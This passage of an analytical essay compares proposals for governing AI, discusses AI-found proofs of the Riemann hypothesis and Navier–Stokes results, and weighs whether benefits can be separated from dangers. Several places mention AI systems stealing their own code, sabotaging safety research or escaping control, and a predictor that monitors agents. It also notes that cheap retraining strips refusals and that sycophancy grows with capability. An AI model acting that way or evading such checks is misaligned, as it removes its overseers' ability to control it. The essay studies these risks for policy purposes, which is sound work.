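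Governments can influence the timing of AI development through access to computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that they could make it cheaper for developers of protective technology. But Sandberg warns that the strategy is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed. This is a serious problem for applying the strategy to open-ended capability research, and the main proposals for AI try to avoid it in different ways.

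### Tools instead of general agents

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, proposes "Tool AI" as a substitute. Tool AI lacks at least one of autonomy (how far a system acts without supervision), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that are strong in all three. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, only in generality.

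The rules he proposes become stricter as these strengths combine:

| Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Official approval of a safety plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm |

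Aguirre would add a cap on computing to these rules. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, until countries agreed to raise the limit. Makers of systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous would also be liable for any harm the systems caused, even if the makers had not been careless. Makers of narrow, weak or passive systems would keep ordinary liability. He hopes that companies would then choose the safer designs out of self-interest.

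Inspectors can check a numerical cap, but it is a crude measure of danger and becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could do within the cap what had once taken almost 100 times as much computing. Aguirre proposes letting an international agency lower the cap.

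In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the online version of a later chapter, Aguirre accepts that a cure for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that biologists with good tools could achieve a great deal in the meantime, and that if people wait until general systems are safe, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. With some 62 million deaths a year, a ten-year wait would exclude about 620 million people, or between 7% and 8% of those now alive. "Almost everyone" is therefore just about fair for a ten-year wait, though not for a fifty-year one.

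### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, argues with Cohen and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the danger comes from systems that combine great ability with goals of their own. They propose a general AI without agency, called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and estimate probabilities but not try to bring anything about.

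The Scientist AI's design has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the data, favouring simple ones. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighting each by its probability. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as a person would, which can include copying people's lies. The Scientist AI would instead treat text as something to explain. If a company writes that its drug works, this is evidence only that the company wrote it, and it may have done so because it wants to sell the drug.

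Suppose that one such drug in ten works. Companies advertise 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that do not. The probability that an advertised drug works is then

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%.

A system that reasoned like this could read any number of advertisements without coming to believe them.

Bengio and colleagues see three uses for their proposed Scientist AI: helping scientists, including in medicine; checking what AI agents propose to do; and helping researchers build more capable systems safely. As a check on an agent, it would estimate the chance that an action causes harm and block the action if the chance is too high. It would also allow for uncertainty in its estimate. For example, if the limit is 1% and it estimates the risk at 0.5%, but finds that the true figure could be as high as 3%, it should block the action.

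They also explain how agency might return. A forecast can change what it describes, as when a prediction about an election affects the vote, and a system with several self-fulfilling forecasts available would in effect be choosing among outcomes. Their remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. They would also give it no memory of earlier queries, so that it could not build up plans. Some of the old risks return if users want a plan of action, though, and they say emergent agency needs more research.

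*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's non-profit LawZero, has since announced a mathematical framework for showing that such a predictor would not pursue goals of its own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio summed up the approach: "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". According to the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, Bengio now thinks that developers could turn the predictor into a capable agent and keep the guarantees. Critics doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice, and fear that the system will come too late because frontier AI is advancing so fast.

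The extension would make the idea more attractive to companies, which Bengio complained are putting heavy resources into agents because they promise quick profits (Fortune, 2026). But it moves away from the simplest argument for the original proposal, that a system which never acts has no use for power. Honesty doesn't prevent misuse either. A perfectly honest predictor could tell a poisoner which compound would be most lethal, so somebody would still have to decide which questions it may answer.

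### Defence first, or a line at superintelligence

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* as an alternative both to accelerating technology in general and to stopping it. He would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filtering, secure software and tools that help the public check claims. He also wants the defences to be decentralised, because he fears that a single authority set up to control AI could itself become a danger.

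This version forbids very little. In a sequel published in January 2025, Buterin favoured legal liability and suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power sharply for a year or two if warning signs appeared. Otherwise he relies on defenders keeping up with attackers. That is a reasonable hope in computer security, where a program repaired against an attack stays repaired, and air filters would help against an engineered virus. A comparable defence against a superintelligence that has escaped control is harder to name, so protection from that danger would depend mostly on liability and the emergency cut in computing power.

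The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement endorses no particular defence, and its preamble welcomes AI tools that could improve health and prosperity, so people who disagree about most other questions in AI policy can sign it.

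The Statement is only a few lines long and does not specify where ordinary research ends and the development of superintelligence begins, so a company could claim that each new model was just a somewhat better assistant. Aguirre's cap sets a clear limit, but in a questionable place. A law would need a clear limit based on the danger that the Statement correctly identifies.

### Restraining research or restraining use

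Aguirre and the Statement's signatories would stop certain systems from being built. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather control how people use such systems than ban their development. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades.

Proponents distinguish inventing AI methods from turning them into products and adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly, but hospitals, banks and power companies adopt them slowly, because they have to reorganise their work and because mistakes are costly and often illegal. The delay gives regulators time to learn from experience, one sector at a time.

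Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that harm usually depends on context that a model doesn't have. A request to write a polite email about an invoice may come from an accountant or a fraudster. The model cannot tell which, but an email provider can check who sent the email, where its links lead and whether thousands of copies went out. The best defences against fraud are therefore outside the model. Trying to keep powerful models out of the wrong hands would mean restricting the models to a few companies or governments, which concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, meaning that society should be able to withstand misuse wherever it comes from.

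Medicine already works largely in this way. Chemists may design almost any molecule, but a company may not sell it until trials show it is safe and effective. This works for drugs because designing a molecule on a computer harms nobody. An altered flu virus, however, could infect the researchers who made it, so governments restrict some virus research at the laboratory stage.

Restricting how frontier AI is used is well suited to dangers such as biased hiring software or bad medical advice, which do harm only when somebody relies on them. It is less suited to a system that could steal its own code or sabotage safety research before its developer had released anything. Aguirre also argues for stopping earlier because a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under great pressure to use it, and others may steal it.

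Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the frightening scenarios assume an organisation would give great power to an untested system, and that ordinary methods such as limited access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs would contain most failures. Their argument relies heavily on the delay between a new capability and its effects, but Mythos Preview's ability to break into software was dangerous without any slow adoption by hospitals or banks. Anthropic's response partly supports them, since the company restricted use and gave defenders access first. However, that response depended on one company's willingness to hold back a model it could have sold.

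### What each would mean for drug discovery

Suppose a research group wants a new antibiotic. It could use a specialised model that predicts which molecules will kill a bacterium, a general predictor that suggests explanations and experiments, or a general agent that reads the literature, plans the work and runs a robotic laboratory. Some people would add a fourth option, building superintelligence and asking it. None of the proposals contains a detailed plan for antibiotics, but their implications are fairly clear.

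| Proposal | Would fund or speed up | Would allow | Would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Specialised models, and tools that chemists direct | A robotic laboratory limited to chemistry, after registration, audits and a safety case | General agents without prior approval, and any model above the computing cap |
| Bengio and colleagues | A predictor that proposes theories and experiments | Agents whose actions a trusted predictor checks | Nothing by law, though they urge developers to turn away from general agents |
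| Buterin | Vaccines, air filtering and early detection of outbreaks | Nearly all drug research, with liability for harm | Large-scale computing for a year or two, in an emergency |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nothing in particular | All the tools and agents short of superintelligence | Superintelligence, even if its purpose is to cure disease |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Better defences and more expert regulators | All the research, including general agents | Unsafe products, at the stage of trials and sale |

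Every proposal in the table would allow the specialised model. An antibiotic found with it would be a clear case of getting the benefit without building a general agent. The proposals differ on the robotic laboratory run by a general agent, which might find the drug sooner and could also work on other things.

Specialised AI can still be harmful. *Panoptic dual-use management*, an Oxford thesis on preventing deliberate pandemics, finds that both language models and AI tools for biological design could create new ways of engineering pathogens and put them within reach of more people. Aguirre's scheme would let anyone train such a design tool without registering it, because it is strong in only one respect. That rule may be right for preventing loss of control, but it looks too lenient for preventing misuse. A supporter of differential technology development would pair the antibiotic project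 with a defence, such as better screening by companies that make DNA to order, so that they can recognise dangerous sequences that are not on any list of known pathogens.

Experiments can help determine how often dangerous and beneficial abilities can be separated in this way, but a planner has to guess before the experiments are done.

### Sorting without foresight

Sandberg gives two examples that count against his own proposal. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet officials saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it in designing a stealth bomber. If military censors in the Cold War could not recognise a military technology, a research council may do no better with AI.

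The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* models Bostrom's urn of inventions. In the model, some inventions reduce the danger of others, but nobody knows how risky an invention is until it exists. If that were strictly true, planners could not favour protective technologies over dangerous ones in advance, and the order in which they arrived would be a matter of luck.

People can sometimes predict whether a technology will be beneficial or harmful. Sandberg points out that solar power is fairly obviously beneficial and a new long-lived poison fairly obviously harmful. Prediction is easier when the danger comes from the technology's defining feature, as when virologists set out to make a virus more transmissible. It is also easier when progress is gradual enough for people to extrapolate from earlier versions, or when a technology spreads slowly enough for them to observe its effects.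 People who disagree about whether a technology is good on balance often agree about what would make it safer.

Sorting does not have to be very accurate to improve on chance. Take 100 proposed projects, half of them protective and half dangerous, and a planner who classifies each correctly 60% of the time. Of the 50 projects that the planner speeds up, 30 will be protective and 20 dangerous, compared with 25 of each if the choice were random. But suppose a dangerous project does twice as much harm as a protective one does good. The planner's programme then scores

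30 − 2 × 20 = −10.

That beats the −25 of a random choice, but it is worse than speeding up nothing. With these stakes, a planner has to be right more than two-thirds of the time for acceleration to do more good than harm on average. Rough sorting is therefore a better guide to clear cases, such as vaccines, than to research whose effects are mixed.

Superintelligence is the hardest technology to classify as one to favour or one to restrain. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies to speed up. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, while having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the same principle to argue for delay. It argues that advanced AI is probably the most dangerous single step ahead,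 so another year of preparation might lower the total risk even if other technologies could not be slowed. It does not support a delay of centuries, because those other technologies would then become the greater danger.

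## Do answers found by AI count as gains in knowledge?

People who defend open-ended AI research for the sake of knowledge got their best evidence in 2026, when general language models began to settle famous problems in mathematics. It is hard to think of AI results that would more clearly count as gains in knowledge.

### From Navier–Stokes to Riemann

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found one that does not, because its speed grows without limit in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) recounts that the day before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan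 Buckmaster had announced a similar result for fluids without friction, accused OpenAI of misconduct, and credited much of his own result to the ideas of two other mathematicians. In October OpenAI released 377 more results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI obtained most of them with a single prompt.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from the number a standard formula predicts. The formula predicts 37,607,950,281 primes below a trillion, which is 38,263 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error at that size is at most about 1.1 million, and that it never grows much faster than the square root of the number below which primes are counted.

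On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had guided the approach, but wrote that the company's model "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it, after volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles, proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and passes several independent checking programs. A 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records successful checks of both versions.

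### When a solution stops being a sign of understanding

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

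People have used solutions to hard mathematical problems as a proxy for understanding, much as schools use exam marks to judge learning. When only people could solve these problems, a solution was good evidence that somebody had understood something new. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it until, ideally, it reached a textbook that students could follow. An AI company can now get a solution before anybody has understood it, so the solution is much weaker evidence of understanding.

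The medallists also fear that pursuing the proxy will damage the goal. Companies that rush to announce solutions leave no time to isolate the new ideas or cite the work behind them. Ideas also need mathematicians who are willing to develop them and pass them on. The declaration contains no data on such damage, which is understandable after a few months, and its signatories accept that AI could also speed up genuine understanding. They are hard to dismiss as simply disliking the technology. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

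M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but finds the declaration disappointing. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish, so it is odd to blame machines for producing a lot of output. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, would address this by giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", one that makes clear how somebody could have thought of each idea. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he admits that nobody can judge such explanations as definitely as proofs: "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." Universities may therefore find it hard to stop rewarding proofs, even if they value explanation.

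### A proof that nobody understands

The philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. A reader of an ordinary proof can believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check every step. If the proof is too long to read, the reader has to trust the computers and the people who ran them.

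The original Riemann proof is certainly too long. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, reading it would take more than 22 years. The shorter version would take about five weeks, although a person could read every line and still miss the main idea. But mathematicians also trust one another for results outside their own fields, as De Toffoli and Duede accept. A handful of independent checking programs are probably more reliable than a tired referee, so the formal proof gives at least as much certainty as an ordinary one, but much less insight. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). The missing explanation is a real loss, though whether to call the result a proof seems to be mostly a question about words.

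Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind whose reply appeared alongside Doğan's, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested. Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", and compares AI to satellite navigation. Finding a ship's longitude once took great ingenuity and earned large rewards. Today anyone can do it without expertise, and few people miss the old way.

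His first example doesn't quite match the Riemann case. No single person had absorbed the whole classification, but each part had authors who understood it, whereas Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics around his proof when he announced it. The navigation example works better for results where people mainly need the answer, as sailors need the position that a satellite receiver gives them. It suits the Riemann hypothesis less well because mathematicians wanted a proof largely in the hope of learning why the hypothesis is true.

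Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, objects to the idea that all mathematicians share one goal. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a spectrum. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, while others mainly want to understand and value problems as a means. He does not want to tell the first group, in which he includes himself, that their attitude is wrong. (He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him.)

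Gowers agrees with the medallists that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with the case of cubes. He listed the differences between successive cubes (1, 7, 19, 37), then the differences between those (6, 12, 18), and saw that these rise by a constant 6. This didn't prove the theorem, but he understood difference sequences much better when he met them later. He did not know that Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. People can therefore still learn from working on a solved problem, though professional mathematicians who repeat known results will struggle to publish them.

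If Gowers is right about the spectrum, an answer can be a goal in its own right. This helps the case for AI research less than it seems to, because someone who loves solving problems may get little pleasure from hearing that a machine has solved one.

### Truth, understanding and the ability to find more

"Knowledge" can mean a truth that somebody has established, a truth that somebody understands, or a community's ability to find more truths. AI has clearly established truths, but how much people have learned from them varies. Mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so its proof changed few opinions about the primes themselves, but it had a wider effect on other work. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and all of those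 conclusions now hold without the "if". People understand many of the arguments that derive these results from the hypothesis.

In August Gowers observed that most of the celebrated AI results up to then were counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Gowers also said that models could prove difficult statements. A counterexample may explain little, but it can be surprising, and it stops people from spending years trying to prove something false.

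Mathematicians are taking longer to understand the proof. Two days after the Riemann announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians filled a Cambridge lecture theatre for Thorne's talk on 1 December. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the proof's ideas. AI may shorten that work, since the systems that helped Rubinstein can help with other guides.

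As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof also seems to need no new kind of mathematics, according to the neuroscientist Tony Zador in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. That makes experts more likely to come to understand it, but it may disappoint those who thought only a deep new insight could settle the problem.

The effect on the community's ability to find more is the least clear. If the community includes AI systems, that ability has grown enormously. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from a model that outsiders could not use. Part of the new ability therefore belongs to companies, whose secrecy limits what other mathematicians can learn from it.

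If only human knowledge counts, there could even be a loss, because people's abilities could decline. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics, yet progress stalls because universities fail to adapt. He presents this as an outcome to avoid, not a prediction. His *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) argues that human understanding can deepen even as producing mathematics depends less on it.

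One reason for optimism is that mathematicians have always done more than prove theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls a result of his whose proof was straightforward. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. Mathematicians can keep doing such work, and Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges them to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. But AI systems may also become good at choosing concepts, and a few months of experience cannot settle what people will still learn to do if they do.

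Those who put knowledge first can therefore claim that AI research has met premise 1 if knowledge means establishing important truths. Their case is weaker if knowledge means understanding, because people still have to do much of the work of understanding what AI finds. The case could fail if AI discourages people from doing that work.

### What it is worth to know sooner

If people would have found a result anyway, AI research deserves credit only for the years it saved. For the Riemann hypothesis, that number is uncertain. As recently as July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s. Just before the proof appeared, they expected it in about 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date. In October, as Zador recalls, Tao predicted that people and AI together might make further progress on the problem around 2050. These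 guesses suggest that AI saved between nine and 24 years, but they all allowed for some help from AI, and people might have taken much longer without it.

Suppose AI proves a result 24 years before people would have, and people go on doing mathematics for another 1,000 years. Without the AI proof they would have had the result for 976 of those years, so the research added about 2.5% to the time they have it. If nobody would otherwise have proved it, the research deserves credit for all 1,000 years. Getting the result early also matters more if it leads to others, because those will come sooner too.

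These sums treat every year of knowing as equally valuable, which suits someone who values knowledge for its own sake. For someone who wants practical uses, an early result has no extra value until somebody can use it. Yates expects no magical new technology from the Riemann proof and compares it to learning the structure of the atom before nuclear power existed. If the first use comes in 2080 and people would have had a proof by 2050 anyway, the 24 years saved will make no practical difference. Similarly, the codes that cryptographers based on prime factors in the 1970s rely on a theorem that Euler published in the 1760s, and they would have arrived no later if he had published it 24 years later.

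Testing for primes is one place to look for a more immediate use, because such codes need very large ones. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test that could settle whether a number is prime, provided a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers the form it needs. For a number of 300 digits, a later version of the test requires about 950,000 trials to be certain. Software in practice might run 40 trials on random values. A number that is not prime has at most one chance in four of passing each trial, so the chance of its passing all of them is at most

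(1/4)⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁴.

The proof guarantees that the slow test works, but the fast one was already safe enough.

Mathematicians who are old now may care a great deal about an earlier proof, since they might not have lived to see a later one. But Alpöge, who had dreamed of the problem since childhood, wrote that he lost "a principal guiding light" because of the proof. The value of having a result sooner therefore seems real but modest when the result has no present use. It could be much larger for results that doctors or engineers are waiting for. Tao said in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) that engineers and physicists will not dig through the latest research papers, so even those results may have to reach textbooks before they are used.

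### Theorems as warning signs

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI sees the Riemann proof mainly as evidence of danger. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky calls the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Earlier results had left open whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit it. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

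He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Weapons usually need about 90%, but reaching 15% takes close to nine-tenths of the separation work needed to get there. The analogy makes the danger sound very near. However, nobody can calculate how far a system that proves theorems is from one that can design its own successor, whereas physicists can calculate how much enrichment work remains. Progress in AI research is also harder to check, since an experiment may take weeks and give an ambiguous answer, while a computer can check a proof exactly.

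In September, before the Riemann proof, 42 other mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the existential risk from AI. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of development and stated that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. That matters because many people dismiss such warnings as company hype. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians can see independently why the speed is worrying. Their expertise helps them judge how fast AI has improved at mathematics, but it doesn't especially help them judge whether AI will escape human control.

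Yudkowsky's broader claim about tasks with a definite test has some support outside mathematics. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, and Mythos Preview is already good at breaking in. As AI gets better at such tasks, it is likely to prove more theorems, and it could also be more useful to attackers.

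## Can the benefits be had without the dangers?

Aguirre, Bengio and Buterin disagree about what to restrain, but all assume that people can keep much of the good in AI and avoid much of the danger. Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, argued in 2025 that separating the two gets harder as understanding deepens.

### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult, like the one that released nerve gas in Japan in the 1990s, asking a superintelligence to design a pandemic virus. Its makers could train it to refuse, but Nielsen doubts that refusals will hold everywhere. Armies, open-source programmers and people who prize truth above all will want systems that refuse less. Removing the refusals is also cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with pandemic agents.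 Engineers can also aim to build systems that understand the world as well as possible, while people will keep arguing about which truths are too dangerous to reveal.

Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors, new materials and much of molecular biology, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", cheap technologies that could kill nearly everyone, similar to what Bostrom calls a "black ball". If there are, an AI system that greatly speeds up science may find them and put them within reach of many more people. This danger remains even if every system obeys its user, because it comes from the power the system gives people.

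The history of nuclear weapons is also somewhat reassuring. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, believed that a very simple nuclear bomb was possible, and at least two people later worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the uranium or plutonium is so hard to get. Physicists may not have been able to develop the rest of their field without also learning how to make a bomb, but governments could still guard the material.

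Biologists have also given up one dangerous branch of their subject. Some had been working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Many of them concluded that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, so they published a warning in the journal *Science* and abandoned the work. The rest of biology carried on. But only a few specialists had the ability to make progress on mirror bacteria, and they could all talk to one another. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give that ability to thousands of people who could not all talk to one another.

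He expects institutions to cope at first by dealing with problems as they appear, as they did with the ozone hole, but he worries about sudden jumps. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

One reply is that a superintelligence could foresee such jumps. Physicists thought of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone had split uranium, so a system instructed to avoid technologies that institutions cannot handle might recognise them in time. That would help only if nearly every powerful system had those instructions, and Nielsen doubts that they would. His argument is strongest for benefits that depend on a deep general understanding of the world, and it may not apply to narrower tools.

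### What specialised systems have delivered

AlphaFold is the usual example of a large benefit from a narrow system, and weather forecasting now provides another. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model every day alongside its physical one. The centre reported gains of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and said that the AI model used about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the physical one. The AI model appears to be of little use to terrorists.

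Progress in materials has been slower. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, proposes crystals with properties the user specifies. In one test, its developers asked for a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. Laboratory partners made one of the suggested compounds and measured 169. That result is encouraging, but it is for a single compound, and much more work would be needed to produce a better battery.

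These problems suited specialised systems because researchers already had plenty of relevant data and a clear way to score an answer. AlphaFold's developers could train it on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, and forecasters have decades of weather records. Alzheimer's researchers have no comparable archive of successful treatments.

Of the benefits Amodei lists, finding a molecule that acts on a known target is the closest to what specialised systems do well. Working out what causes Alzheimer's suits them much less, because researchers have to combine evidence from genetics, brain scans, animal experiments and failed trials, and decide what to test next. That seems to need general ability, whether in people or in machines. The mathematical proofs of 2026 came from general models.

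In drug discovery, general ability may matter more for choosing the right target than for speed. Insilico took about 18 months to reach a candidate drug. If a general agent did the same work in six months, patients would get the drug a year sooner, in a process that often takes more than ten years. But if a better understanding of disease raised the success rate of drugs in human trials from about 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. The best medical case for general systems therefore depends on a deep understanding of biology, the kind of knowledge that Nielsen expects to be dangerous.

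General models can also build specialised ones. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether AI coding agents could build and train working versions of published biological tools, given limited descriptions, training resources, and fixed budgets of time and computing. Their version of a tool that designs protein sequences came close to the original, and their version of a tool that generates molecules matched or beat the published results on one measure. No attempt clearly succeeded with the protein-design tool RFD3. The agents may have remembered some of the original work from their training, so the experiment does not show how well they would do with a tool that was not in their training data.

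The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers withhold details of their tools partly to prevent misuse. If a general agent can fill in the missing details, withholding them offers much less protection. Keeping specialised tools safe may then depend on what people allow general agents to do.

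### Abilities that arrive together

Selective restraint would be easier if developers could improve a general model's safe abilities without improving its dangerous ones. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined the related question of whether common tests of AI safety measure anything separate from general ability.

They took 26 chat models and a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning. With a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, they found the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. They used this combination as a score for general capability. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure was Spearman's correlation,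 which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. If five models have the same order in both rankings except that two neighbours swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed ones −100%.

| Safety test | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
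|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
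| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at about 68% on average, so the tests in the top four rows are hardly different from capability tests. A company could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on those tests as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

The results give mixed support for selective restraint. Some desirable qualities improved along with general capability, which is convenient for developers but gives them no way to get those qualities alone. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, got worse as models improved. Fairness between groups had little to do with capability, so researchers could work on it separately. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which tests would be independent of general capability, so intuition is a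 poor guide to which abilities a developer could hold back.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation only describes how abilities have developed so far. Children's height and reading ability also rise together, but a teacher can help a short child learn to read. Developers who try to separate two abilities might succeed even if ordinary training does not separate them.

Researchers can remove material relevant to a dangerous use from a model's data before training. AISI has tried this with protein models. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering weakened the targeted ability without spoiling the models' other abilities. But further training may restore the targeted ability. The method is therefore promising for models that stay on a company's own computers, but less so for those that anyone can download and retrain, which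 include most specialised biological models.

### Help for novices in a laboratory

A company can try to stop people from using a model's dangerous ability instead of removing it. How much this matters depends on how much help the model would otherwise give. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of that question in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a type of virus that gene therapists use. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results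 did not know who had used AI.

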